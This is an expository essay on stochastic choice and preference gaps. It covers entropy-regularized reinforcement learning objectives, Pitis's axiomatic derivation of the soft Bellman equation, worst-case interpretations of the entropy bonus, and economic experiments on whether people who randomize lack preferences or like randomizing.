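Ok and Tserenjigmid also applied their test to Tversky's 1969 experiment and a 2011 replication. The 26 subjects chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. With so few options, a random utility model fits pairwise choices if the probabilities along every three-step cycle sum to at most 2. Sixteen subjects met this condition. Seven of them violated moderate stochastic transitivity, and four of those also violated the weak form, so fitting a random utility model did not guarantee even that a subject's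 majority preferences were transitive. Nine of the 26 subjects were maximally rational.

These counts treat observed frequencies as exact probabilities. After 20 choices, a frequency near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so some apparent violations could be due to chance. The test is also strict for people who rarely randomize, because a single cycle of choices made with certainty is enough to fail it at every λ. In a larger experiment with 144 subjects and 79 pairs of options, it classified 122 subjects as minimally rational, most of whom rarely randomized.

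### Can we recover the average utility?

We could still define one preference by averaging the utilities that the agent draws, so that the agent prefers x to y if x has the higher average utility. This ranking is complete and transitive because each option has a single average. But we cannot infer the ranking from choice probabilities.

The table shows utilities that fit the two-lengths agent's coin tosses. On heads, each short trajectory has 10 more utility than the long one with the same pay. The two versions differ only in how much the agent favours long trajectories on tails.

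| | s1 | s2 | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, both versions | 11 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Tails, version 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Average, version 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Tails, version 2 | 1 | 2 | 31 | 32 |
| Average, version 2 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 17 |

The average ranks trajectories by pay alone in version 1, but puts both long trajectories above both short ones in version 2. The agent makes the same choices in both versions because a larger difference in utility doesn't change which option is best.

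*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) states the general result, which it describes as well known among specialists. If an agent sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, and we assume nothing about the noise, we cannot infer from its choice probabilities which option has the higher average utility. Even if it chooses x 99% of the time, y could have the higher average, because the rare draws that favour y could favour it by an enormous amount.

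One common solution is to assume that the difference in utility between two options varies symmetrically around its average. The option that the agent chooses more than half the time then has the higher average utility. Independent Gumbel noise satisfies this condition, which is why ranking options by fixed utility agrees with the majority reading for a softmax.

But symmetry can fail in ordinary cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider a choice between 1 for certain and a lottery with a 5% chance of paying 20. The utility of an amount m is m^α, where α is the agent's tolerance for risk and varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. The agent takes the lottery only when α is above 1, which happens 40% of the time. Yet the lottery's average utility is about 0.05 higher than the certain payment's, because its advantage can reach 2.31 while its disadvantage never exceeds 0.83. An observer who assumed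 symmetry would conclude that the agent prefers the certain payment.

Response times can help if the agent decides faster when the options are further apart in utility. There is good evidence for this in people, who take longer even to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close. Let D be the utility of x minus the utility of y in a given draw. Its average is

E[D] = ∫ (P(D > v) − P(D < −v)) dv,

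where v runs from zero to infinity. If larger differences always lead to faster choices, then the agent chooses x before a given time when D is above some v, and chooses y before that time when D is below −v. So if, by every point in time, the agent has chosen x at least as often as y, the integrand is never negative. It follows that x has an average utility at least as high as y's.

For example, suppose an agent chooses x 60 times out of 100. If finished choices of x outnumber those of y at every point in time, the observer can conclude that the agent weakly prefers x on average. If 20 of the first 30 choices to finish are of y, the observer can draw no conclusion, because those fast choices may reflect large differences in favour of y. In the lottery example, the fastest choices all go to the lottery, so the method avoids the mistaken conclusion that the agent prefers the certain payment.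 It also can't show that the agent prefers the lottery, because the agent chooses the certain payment more often overall. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the method recovers every preference correctly when the noise is symmetric.

Response times still cannot show whether the agent has a preference gap, because the method assumes that each option has an average utility. In version 1 of the table, the two-lengths agent chooses between s2 and l1 with even odds, but it would choose s2 slightly faster, since the utility differences are 11 and 9. The method would count this as a preference for s2. It also uses the speed of a choice to put utilities from different draws on a common scale. Choices alone don't provide that scale, because multiplying all the utilities on tails by ten leaves every choice unchanged. For many artificial agents, speed doesn't provide it either. A program that calculates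 softmax probabilities and samples from them usually takes equally long whether the values are close together or far apart.

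## Is the entropy bonus itself a preference, and is it complete?

An agent's average utility is hard to recover from its choices, but the designers of an entropy-regularized agent can also look at the objective they wrote. The objective scores every policy by its expected value plus the temperature times its entropy. In this section, an agent prefers one policy to another if the first has a higher score. Since scores are numbers, these preferences are complete and transitive.

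The best argument that a random chooser has complete preferences is probably that it randomizes because it ranks a random policy above all others, not because it lacks a ranking.

### How the objective ranks policies

Suppose a menu contains an option x worth 1 and an option y worth 0, and the temperature is 1. A policy is then a probability of choosing x.

| Probability of x | Expected value | Entropy | Score |
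|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.193 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
| 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.269 | 1.193 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The softmax policy, which chooses x 73.1% of the time, has the highest score. A policy that always takes the same option has zero entropy, so its score is the value of that option. Ranking the policies by score therefore also ranks the options by value, and this ranking agrees with the majority reading.

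By the sweetening test, ties in this ranking show indifference rather than a preference gap. The agent ranks choosing x half the time equal to choosing it about 92.4% of the time, but an extra 0.001 for following either policy would make it prefer that policy.

But the argument relies on the objective, not the agent's behaviour. Any objective that assigns numbers to policies ranks them completely, so the completeness comes from how the designers wrote the objective. Other descriptions also fit the behaviour. For example, an agent with Gumbel shocks to its rewards chooses exactly like this one but has no taste for randomizing. Kang and colleagues do not consider this difference critical for their purposes, because an observer infers the same rewards under both descriptions, but it is critical for deciding whether the agent likes to randomize.

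The agent's choices between menus don't clearly show a preference for randomizing either. Suppose one door leads to a room with both x and y, and another to a room with only x. The first room is worth 1.313 to the agent and the second is worth 1, but the agent also chooses between the doors by a softmax, so it takes the first only 58% of the time. On the certainty reading, it has no preference between the rooms. An observer who doubts that a 73% majority shows a preference for x has even more reason to doubt that a 58% majority shows a preference for randomizing.

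### Why the ranking violates independence

The entropy-regularized objective violates the independence axiom, because mixing two policies with a third in the same proportions can reverse the preference between them. In the example, the agent prefers always taking x, which scores 1, to always taking y, which scores 0. Mixing each policy in equal parts with always taking x leaves the first policy's score at 1. The second becomes an even chance of x and y, which scores 1.193, so the agent now prefers it.

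An agent that maximizes expected utility values a mixture at the weighted average of its parts, so it never prefers a mixture to its best part. But here the menu is worth 1.313, although its best member is worth 1. More generally, mixing two different policies with equal scores always produces a policy with a higher score.

The multi-utility representation of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok keeps independence and gives up completeness. The entropy-regularized objective ranks policies completely but violates independence, so it doesn't justify describing a random chooser as a standard expected-utility maximizer over policies.

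### Deliberate randomization in economics

Economists proposed rankings of this kind long before reinforcement learning researchers used them. In 1985, Mark Machina suggested that people might choose at random because they have preferences over lotteries that violate independence. If W(p) is the value of lottery p to the agent, the agent chooses from menu A the probabilities that solve

max W(p), over all lotteries p that it can make by mixing options in A.

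The agent gains nothing by randomizing if W is linear in the probabilities, as in expected utility, but may do best by randomizing if W favours mixtures.

Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki studied a more specific form in 2015, called additive perturbed utility. Their agent maximizes

Σ [p(a) u(a) − c(p(a))],

where u(a) is the utility of option a and c is a strictly convex function, so that concentrating probability on one option becomes increasingly costly. Setting c(p) = τ p log p gives the entropy-regularized objective. Pitis cites their result that Luce's axiom singles out this function among the possible costs.

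Other cost functions can lead the agent to never choose some options. With c(p) = p² and options worth 2, 1 and 0, it chooses the first 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never. In pairs, it always chooses the option worth 2 over the one worth 0, but it sometimes chooses the worse option when the values differ by only 1. On the certainty reading, its preferences over options form a semiorder, like those of a softmax agent with a threshold. Its objective still ranks all policies, so a complete ranking of policies doesn't guarantee that the agent's choices reveal a complete ranking of options.

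*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) also builds its model on Machina's idea. The agent chooses probabilities that give it the lottery it most prefers among those available from the menu. A working-paper version examines agents with cautious expected utility. Such an agent has a set of utility functions, finds the sure amount of money that is as good as the lottery under each function, and values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts.

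Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that deliberate randomization in their model must violate regularity, because options can complement each other. Suppose the holidaymaker doesn't know whether she will want sun or quiet. The coast is worth 4 to her if she wants sun and 0 if she wants quiet, the mountains are worth 0 and 4, and a city break is worth 1 either way. She judges each lottery by the lower of its two expected values. Offered the coast and the city, she always takes the city, since any chance of the coast lowers her worst case. If we add the mountains, she tosses a fair coin between the coast and the mountains, which is worth 2 whatever she turns out to want. Adding the mountains has raised the probability of the coast from zero to one half, which no random utility model allows.

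A softmax agent never violates regularity, so it doesn't fit their model even if it likes to randomize. This is because their agent cares only about the final lottery, not who produces it, whereas an entropy bonus rewards only the agent's own randomizing. Suppose we give our agent a machine that delivers x with probability 0.731 and y otherwise. An agent that cared only about the final lottery would value the machine as highly as its own best policy. Our agent values it at only 0.731, which is 0.582 less than choosing for itself with the same probabilities.

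### Separating chance from choice

Pitis uses this difference to defend the entropy bonus. He argues that independence should hold for chance, where the environment imposes an outcome, but not for choice, where the agent selects one. He calls the extra 0.582 an "option premium". He thinks the agent should like a policy at least as much as an external lottery with the same outcomes and probabilities, because under the policy it could still change its mind.

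His theorem starts from two axioms about chance. The first applies the usual conditions of expected utility, including independence, to lotteries over base prospects. A base prospect consists of a starting state and a deterministic plan, so all its randomness comes from the environment. The second axiom, dynamic consistency, requires an agent comparing plans that begin with the same action to prefer the one with the higher expected value in the states that follow. Together, the axioms imply that an action's value is its reward plus the discounted expected value of what comes next.

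They don't determine the value of a state in which the agent will choose at random. Pitis assumes that the same formula still applies to the actions leading to such a state, and uses two further axioms, each with two parts, to find its value:

- Policy IIA: the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
- Value IIA: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. The same function must relate probability to loss in every menu.
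- Policy monotonicity: an action with a higher value has a higher probability.
- Value monotonicity: raising the values of actions never lowers the value of the menu.

The theorem applies when there are at least three actions and discount factors are below one. In that case, an agent satisfies all of these conditions if and only if, for some temperature τ, it follows a softmax policy that maximizes expected value plus τ times entropy, and its values satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

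The first step of the proof is the argument that Policy IIA and monotonicity lead to the exponential. The second step, which is new, derives the entropy bonus. Let f(p) be the value that a menu loses when we remove an action with probability p. A menu of two actions is worth q₁ + f(p₂), because removing the second action leaves only the first. By the same reasoning, it is worth q₂ + f(p₁). Setting these equal and using the softmax formula for q₁ − q₂ gives

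f(p) − f(1 − p) = τ log(p/(1 − p)).

The function f(p) = −τ log(1 − p) solves this equation, but so do others. A third action rules them out. We can build a menu of three by starting with the first action and adding the other two in either order, and the menu must have the same value both ways:

f(p₂/(1 − p₃)) + f(p₃) = f(p₃/(1 − p₂)) + f(p₂).

The fractions appear because removing an action with probability p₃ divides the other probabilities by 1 − p₃.

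Let h(p) = f(p) + τ log(1 − p). The logarithms cancel, so h satisfies the same equation for three actions. It also approaches zero as p approaches zero, and monotonicity ensures that it has no jumps. Suppose h has a positive maximum M at some probability p₀. If we set p₃ = p₀ and p₂ = p₀(1 − p₀), both terms on the left are h(p₀), so the left side is 2M. Neither term on the right can exceed M, so both must equal M, and one of them is h(p₀(1 − p₀)). Repeating this step gives probabilities that approach zero at which h still equals M, which contradicts h approaching zero there. The same argument rules out a negative minimum, so h is zero everywhere and f(p) = −τ log(1 − p).

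We can find the value of any menu by adding its actions one at a time. With values 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the menu with only the first action has a value of 2. The second action has a probability of 0.269 in the menu of two, so it adds −log(1 − 0.269), or 0.313. The third has a probability of 0.090 in the full menu and adds 0.094. The total is about 2.408, the log-sum-exp of the three values. The last step of the proof substitutes the log-sum-exp formula into the equation for the value of an action, which gives the soft Bellman equation.

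### What the theorem assumes

The theorem can't show that a random chooser has complete preferences, because its first axiom assumes them for base prospects. Pitis requires strict preference to be asymmetric and negatively transitive. Negative transitivity means that if the agent doesn't prefer x to y and doesn't prefer y to z, it doesn't prefer x to z. If we count every pair without a strict preference as a tie, these two conditions are equivalent to a complete and transitive weak preference. The axioms for choice then assign a number to every menu, so preferences over menus can't have gaps either.

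Pitis concedes that Value IIA is "a strong assumption" and that much of his result depends on it. Ordinary averaging violates it because, when an agent picks uniformly among actions of equal value, removing one leaves the menu's value unchanged, whether the agent chose that action half the time or a third of the time. Pitis shows that, given his other assumptions, we could replace the two conditions on menu values with a single one: a tiny increase in an action's value must raise the menu's value by that increase times the action's probability. We could also assume the form studied by Fudenberg and colleagues. Each of these approaches assumes the same relationship between choice probabilities and value.

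Pitis also says that the axioms do not explain why choosing is valuable. His informal reason is that an agent that chooses for itself can adapt, for instance if it is still learning. But the bonus is the same size when there is nothing left to learn. At a temperature of 1, a menu of two identical actions, each worth 1, is worth 1.693, and a menu of a thousand such actions is worth 7.908. It is hard to see how choosing among a thousand identical actions could be worth so much. Pitis accepts that IIA fails for similar actions, so he could reject this example, but then his theorem would no longer support the bonus for such menus.

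He mentions another possible explanation. An agent that repeatedly takes the highest of several noisy value estimates may have errors that roughly follow a Gumbel distribution. Like the agent with Gumbel shocks, it would then be trying to take the best action every time, and the premium would not reflect a taste for choosing.

### Randomizing as protection against the worst case

We can also derive the entropy bonus from caution about the reward. The agent then randomizes because it acts as if an opponent could change the reward after seeing its policy. For any policy p,

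Σ p(a) q(a) + τ H(p) = min Σ p(a) [q(a) − τ log m(a)],

where the minimum runs over all probability vectors m on the actions in the menu. Each m defines a different reward function, in which action a is worth q(a) − τ log m(a).

The proof uses Gibbs' inequality. Since log t is at most t − 1 for every positive t,

Σ p(a) log(m(a)/p(a)) ≤ Σ p(a) (m(a)/p(a) − 1) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the actions with positive probability under p. So −Σ p(a) log m(a) is never smaller than −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is the entropy, and the two are equal when m = p. Multiplying by τ and adding the expected value proves the claim.

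*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) proves this result for multi-step tasks. The next table applies it to the options worth 1 and 0. The reward functions in the three middle columns come from vectors m that give x a probability of 0.5, 0.731 and 0.9.

| Policy | x worth 1.693, y worth 0.693 | Both worth 1.313 | x worth 1.105, y worth 2.303 | Worst case over all m |
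|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 1.693 | 1.313 | 1.105 | 1 |
| x 73.1% of the time | 1.424 | 1.313 | 1.427 | 1.313 |
| x half the time | 1.193 | 1.313 | 1.704 | 1.193 |

Each policy's worst-case value equals its score in the first table, so the softmax policy again has the highest value. Under its worst reward function, both options are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to change its probabilities, but the softmax policy is the only one that guarantees at least 1.313 against every reward function in the set. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the worst-case interpretation to regularizers other than entropy.

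A strange feature of this set is that every reward function in it makes each option worth at least as much as before, because log m(a) is never positive. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge this. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, object that the agent is then protected only against increases in reward. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy u. If d(a) is the amount that the opponent subtracts from the value of action a, the opponent must satisfy

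Σ u(a) exp(d(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

It can therefore lower some values only if it raises others. In the worst case for our softmax agent with a uniform reference policy, the value of x falls from 1 to 0.620 and the value of y rises from 0 to 0.620.

On this menu, the penalty lowers every policy's score by log 2, so the agent's choices don't change. But it ranks menus differently. Adding y to a menu with only x raises the menu's value from 1 to 1.313 with the entropy bonus, but lowers it from 1 to 0.620 with the penalty. An observer who sees the agent choose only from this menu can't tell whether it prefers to have a second option or prefers to avoid one. Pitis excludes the penalty through Value IIA, so the choice between the bonus and the penalty depends on that axiom.

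### Does the agent want protection?

An agent that maximizes the worst case doesn't need to like randomness. It would take x every time if it knew that x was worth 1 and y was worth 0. The bonus then reflects the agent's caution about what the reward is, and the agent randomizes to protect itself against the worst case, as a rock-paper-scissors player does.

Experiments support the claim that such policies are robust, but they are weaker evidence of what the agents prefer. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal and then added an obstacle. The robot trained without an entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the one trained with the bonus used many routes, some of which still worked. In a second test on four control tasks, agents trained with and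 without the bonus all earned high ordinary rewards, but only those trained with it did well under the worst reward in the set. The second result is nearly guaranteed, because the worst-case reward is equivalent to the entropy-regularized objective.

The 2019 paper by Eysenbach and Levine also describes a task in which randomizing is useful without an opponent. A cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2. An agent without memory looks in one jar at a time until it finds the cookie. If it always looks left, it may never find the cookie. If it looks left with probability p, it needs 0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p) attempts on average. This is lowest when p is two thirds, at 1.8 attempts, compared with 2 if the agent tosses a fair coin or matches the 80–20 odds. The agent randomizes only to find the cookie sooner, but an entropy-regularized agent at a temperature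 of 1 chooses with the same probabilities if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of the probability that the jar holds the cookie.

A taste for choosing, caution about the reward, and a search without memory all lead to the same softmax policy, so we can't tell from the objective alone which interpretation is correct.

### One set of reward functions, two preference relations

The worst-case rule ranks every policy because it assigns each one a number. Unanimity over the same set of reward functions ranks no two different policies. Suppose p is more likely than p′ to choose action a. By making m(a) small enough, we can make a so valuable that p scores higher than p′. Since probabilities add up to one, p′ must be more likely than p to choose some other action b, and making m(b) small enough makes p′ score higher. So there is a gap between any two different policies, even between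 always taking x and always taking y.

A smaller set gives a more useful relation. With two options, suppose m must give each a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The advantage it gives y over x is then at most τ log 9, so all the reward functions rank x above y exactly when x's value exceeds y's by more than τ log 9. This is the threshold reading with a cutoff of 0.9. We can therefore describe the same softmax agent as having preference gaps wherever neither option's choice probability exceeds the cutoff, or as having a complete ranking of policies by their worst cases.

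The same ambiguity affects the two-lengths example. The coin-tossing agent's utilities for s1, s2, l1 and l2 were 11, 12, 1 and 2 on heads, and 1, 2, 11 and 12 on tails. Requiring both utility functions to agree leaves a preference gap between every short trajectory and every long one. Suppose instead that the agent ranks policies by the lower of their two expected utilities. It always takes s2 over s1, since this raises both expected utilities. It tosses a fair coin between s2 and l2, because this gives an expected utility of 7 under either function, while taking either trajectory for certain gives only 2 under one of them. A fair coin is also best between s1 and l2, where the lower expected utility is 6.5. This agent makes exactly the choices in the two-lengths example, but its preferences over policies are complete.

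It also makes the sweetening test misleading. If we add five dollars to l2 and count each dollar as one unit of utility, the agent still chooses between s1 and l2 with exactly even odds. The odds stay even as long as the two trajectories' pay differs by less than ten dollars, and a larger difference between the two functions would extend this range. Yet the agent prefers getting l2 for certain to getting s1 for certain, because l2's worst case is 2 and s1's is 1 even before we add the money. It randomizes because it prefers an even coin toss between them to getting either for certain. An observer who took random choice to show a lack of preference would wrongly infer a gap.

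Adding an option z worth 5 under both functions distinguishes the worst-case agent from one that draws a utility function at random. When the choice is between s2 and z, the agent that draws a function chooses s2 half the time, while the worst-case agent always chooses z. But if l2 is also available, the worst-case agent goes back to tossing a coin between s2 and l2. It therefore violates regularity, like the holidaymaker who takes the coast only when the mountains are also on offer.

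## Is random choice in people a sign of preference gaps?

Nobody wrote an objective for the holidaymaker, so we have to infer from her behaviour why she wavers. Economists have studied people who choose repeatedly between the same lotteries, and the results count against the simplest explanation, that people have one fixed ranking and choose with some noise. It is less clear whether these people have preference gaps or like to randomize, because both explanations predict much the same behaviour in most of the experiments.

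On the certainty reading, a person prefers x to y if she always chooses x over y. An experimenter can rule out a preference either way by seeing her choose x at one time and y at another, but can never confirm a preference, because people face each choice only a few times.

### Indifference or indecision?

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) points out that it is not obvious how to tell indifference from indecision using choice data. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a method in 2006, and Ok and Tserenjigmid extended it to random choice in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (2022). If a person prefers neither of two options to the other, she is indifferent between them when both compare in the same way with every other option, and she has a preference gap when some third option compares differently with them. The sweetening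 test is a special case in which the third option is an improved version of one of the two.

Suppose we know every option the holidaymaker is willing to take from each menu. She would take either option from a menu of the coast and the mountains, and either option from a menu of the mountains and the coast with breakfast. She would never take the plain coast if the coast with breakfast is available, so she would take the mountains or the coast with breakfast from a menu of all three.

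No complete and transitive ranking fits these choices. If she ranked the coast and the mountains equally, adding a third option could not make only one of them unacceptable. Her choices therefore violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. Eliaz and Ok replaced it with a weaker axiom, which requires her to accept an option X from a menu if, for every option Y she accepts there, she accepts X from some menu that also contains Y. Her choices satisfy this axiom because she never accepts the plain coast when the coast with breakfast is available, so she doesn't have to accept it from the menu of three. Eliaz and Ok proved that choices satisfy the weaker axiom exactly when some transitive preference, possibly with gaps, explains them.

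The method's result depends on which options the experimenter offers. If the coast and the mountains are the only options, there is no third option that she could compare differently with each, so the method counts her as indifferent even if she has a gap. The method can also wrongly find a gap, as the sweetening test can, when a person merely fails to notice small differences in value.

### Three causes of random choice

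Ok and Tserenjigmid treat an option as acceptable if the agent chooses it with positive probability. They then define three possible causes of random choice:

- Indifference: the agent has a complete ranking with ties, and chooses at random among all the best options in the menu.
- Lack of strict preference: the agent's preferences may have gaps, and it chooses at random among all the options to which it prefers nothing else in the menu.
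- Experimentation: the agent has a complete ranking but sometimes tries a worse option. Its most frequent choices from any menu must be the best ones, and it must never choose a worse option more often than a better one.

Under both of the first two causes, an option chosen with positive probability from a large menu must keep a positive probability when we remove other options. Under indifference, an option must also have a positive probability in the large menu if the agent sometimes chooses it over at least one of the options chosen from that menu, whereas under lack of strict preference, this requirement applies only if the agent sometimes chooses it over each of them.

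In the two-lengths example, the agent chooses s1 half the time and l2 half the time from the menu of s1, l1 and l2. Since it sometimes chooses l1 over s1, indifference would require it to sometimes choose l1 from the full menu, but it never does. It also never chooses l1 over l2, so its choices are compatible with a lack of strict preference. Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example with these probabilities and find it much more reasonable to call the person indecisive.

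| Agent | Indifference | Lack of strict preference | Experimentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy over three routes | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Agent in the two-lengths example | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| Person who takes her favourite of three or more options 90% of the time and her second choice 10% | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

A softmax policy trivially fits indifference because it gives every option a positive probability. A person who chooses x over y 99 times out of 100 also fits indifference, although Ok and Tserenjigmid think she more plausibly prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood. They therefore treat each set of conditions as necessary but not sufficient for the cause of random choice it describes.

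The two-lengths agent doesn't fit experimentation, even if it takes long trajectories 60% of the time, the rate that gave it a complete ranking on the majority reading. When it chooses from s1, l1 and l2, it takes s1 40% of the time and never takes l1, so l1 cannot rank above s1. When it chooses between s1 and l1 alone, it takes l1 60% of the time, so l1 cannot rank below s1 either, and the two must tie. It always takes s2 over s1, so s2 must rank above both. But it takes l1 over s2 60% of the time, which contradicts that ranking.

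Ok and Tserenjigmid leave out fluctuating tastes and deliberate randomizing. Either can produce the choices in the two-lengths example, and those choices are still consistent with a lack of strict preference. To distinguish these causes from preference gaps, an experimenter has to vary something besides the menu, such as the time between choices.

### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries. Ten questions each appeared four times over 40 rounds, with the repetitions far apart and unannounced. Later, seven of the questions appeared three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. Only one randomly selected round from these two parts counted for payment, so the students could not build a portfolio of lotteries by varying their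 answers.

When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once, compared with 71% when the repetitions were in a row. Almost all the changes came in four hard questions, in which neither lottery was obviously better. In one, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal probability, while the second always paid between 32 and 56. Even with the repetitions in a row, 45% of the students changed their answer to this question.

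If people chose at random because their mood changed or because they thought the question through again, they should give the same answer when asked three times within a few seconds. Only 23% of the students fit this pattern, varying their answers when the repetitions were far apart but not when they were in a row, while 61% varied them in both cases. On the hard questions, the median student took seven seconds to answer the first of three consecutive repetitions and two seconds to answer each of the others. Two seconds is about as long as it took to move the mouse, so the students were probably not reconsidering.

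Noise that depends only on the difference in value doesn't fit well either. In one easy question, the lotteries' average payoffs differed by only half a token, but one lottery never paid less than the other. Only 6% of students changed their answer when the repetitions were far apart. In a hard question where the averages differed by 7.25 tokens, 39% did. A softmax over average payoffs with one temperature would predict more changes in the easy question than in the hard one. A nested logit could fit these results by assuming less noise between similar lotteries.

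In one of the four spaced repetitions, students could also pay one token, worth five cents, to let a simulated coin choose the lottery, and 29% did so at least once. This counts against models in which people draw a new expected-utility function for each choice. Someone who maximizes expected utility gains nothing by randomizing, so she would never pay for the coin, whichever utility function she had drawn.

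Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the students wanted to give different answers. In a questionnaire, 79% of those who gave different answers when a question was repeated in a row said they did so on purpose, and most of these mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. In shorter experiments, students also changed their answers when the stakes were ten times as high (13 of 26 students), when payments came at different dates (16 of 47) and when money was divided among three people (24 of 57).

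They concede that a person's utility could still fluctuate between consecutive questions. None of the models they compare includes preference gaps, which is a bigger problem for our question. A person with a gap might pick either lottery on a whim each time. She would then vary her answers in both conditions, but only on the hard questions, and she would answer the repetitions quickly. She might pay for the coin, since losing five cents need not make the coin worse than either lottery under every utility function she considers. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try", which fits a gap at least as well as a taste for randomizing.

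Agranov and Ortoleva reject indifference as an explanation for random choice, arguing that exact ties should be rare and occur only between lotteries of nearly equal value. This argument doesn't apply to preference gaps, which can persist even when one option improves a lot.

### How large an improvement ends the randomizing?

In a later experiment, reported in *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva measured how far an option could improve before people stopped randomizing. They recruited 165 students in Irvine and analysed the choices of the 148 who never chose a clearly worse option. One question asked students to choose between an even chance of $20 or nothing and a sure amount, which rose from $0 to $20 over 19 rows. In each row, students could take either option or have a computer choose between them with a probability they set in steps of ten percentage points.

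A person with one complete ranking that satisfies independence has a reason to randomize in at most one row, where the two options are tied. But 72% of the students randomized in more than one row, on average for sure amounts from $5.30 to $11.90. If we count only rows where students gave each option at least a 40% chance, 53% still randomized in more than one row, on average for sure amounts from $8.30 to $10.90.

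This works like a sweetening test. A student with the average range would randomize between the lottery and $6, and would still randomize if the sure amount rose to $9, so she is not indifferent in either row. However, the test doesn't distinguish a preference gap from a taste for randomizing, because the agent that protected its worst case would also pass it.

Noise seems an unlikely explanation, because students' probabilities changed in an orderly way from row to row. Also, if students had a single ranking with some noise, they should randomize less as the sure amount moves away from the point of indifference, but many randomized in about half the rows.

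To explain the results with complete preferences, Agranov and Ortoleva must assume that people have a strong taste for mixtures. Choosing at random between lotteries creates a lottery over lotteries, which people usually dislike, so the taste for mixtures has to outweigh this dislike. Cautious expected utility isn't enough, because it rules out a preference for mixing a lottery with a sure amount.

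A simpler explanation is that people have preference gaps and randomize because they don't know how to compare the options. The students also answered the same questions in ordinary lists that forced them to choose. On the question above, among students who had a range and switched at most once in the ordinary list, 82% switched at an amount inside their range. Across the three questions the students answered in both formats, forced choices tended to fall near or beyond the cautious end of the narrower range. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore suggest that people may have gaps and choose cautiously when forced. They don't claim to have established this, and they note that economists can derive cautious expected utility either from complete preferences or from a rule for completing preferences with gaps.

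The 0 to 10 answer scale may also have encouraged people to randomize by choosing numbers in the middle. Agranov and Ortoleva reply that students who only wanted to please the experimenters could have randomized in far fewer rows. But they also report that people randomized little in two earlier experiments when they could get an even draw by answering "I am not sure what to choose" or "I am indifferent". How much people randomize may therefore depend partly on how the experimenter describes randomizing.

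### Choices with unknown odds

One of those two experiments comes from Cettolin and Riedl (2019), *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, the study that most directly compares preference gaps with a taste for randomizing. It offered people risky prospects, whose odds they knew, and ambiguous prospects, whose odds they didn't know. A person may be unable to rank an ambiguous prospect against a risky one because she has no single estimate of the unknown odds.

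About half the participants made choices that are inconsistent with preferences that are both complete and satisfy certainty independence. Certainty independence requires a preference between two prospects to stay the same when we mix both with the same sure outcome in the same proportions. These participants could have had preference gaps, or complete preferences that violate certainty independence, for instance because they liked to randomize.

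Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to separate these explanations. Of the participants in question, about half behaved as if they had preference gaps and about a third as if they liked to randomize between risky and ambiguous prospects. The rest fitted both explanations. If we apply these proportions to the whole sample, the gap explanation alone fits about a quarter of all participants.

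Further experiments ruled out mistakes, regret aversion and distorted probabilities as causes of the pattern. They also ruled out intransitive indifference between options with known odds, which matters because a failure to notice small differences can look like a gap. Cettolin and Riedl therefore provide better evidence for gaps than the experiments that only measure randomizing. Still, a more general complete preference for mixtures might explain the same choices. Their result concerns gaps caused by unknown odds, so it doesn't show that people have gaps when they know all the probabilities.

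### What forced choice hides

If an experimenter requires an answer, a person with a preference gap has to give one, and it looks the same as an answer that expresses a preference. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) compared forced and optional choice by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to name a patient in each of 15 questions. Another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin, which they did in 30% of their answers.

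The forced group named the more popular patient in 83% of answers. If people flip coins only between patients they consider equal, we can count each flip as half a vote for each patient, which puts the more popular patient's share in the optional group at 77%. If we discard the flips instead, the share is 89%. McElfresh and colleagues found that both figures differed significantly from the forced group's. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin named the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose.

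Many of these people seem to have leaned towards one patient, so the coin flips did not simply mark ties. We would expect such a lean from noise around a ranking, but a person with a preference gap can have one too. McElfresh and colleagues propose several models that each treat the coin flip as a third option in a softmax. In one, people flip more often when the patients have similar overall value. In another, they flip unless one patient is sufficiently better on every feature, so they can remain undecided when the overall values are far apart.

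This was a small pilot study with hypothetical choices. People may also flip a coin between patients because they think it is fair or because they don't want to be responsible for the decision. In that case, they prefer to randomize and may have no preference gap.

When people are forced to choose, preference gaps or a taste for randomizing can also look like mistakes. In the ordinary lists of the Irvine experiment, 51 of the 148 students switched back and forth at least once, even though the option on one side improved from row to row. Of those 51, 45 also randomized over a range when they had the chance, so their switching may not be just noise, as researchers usually assume.

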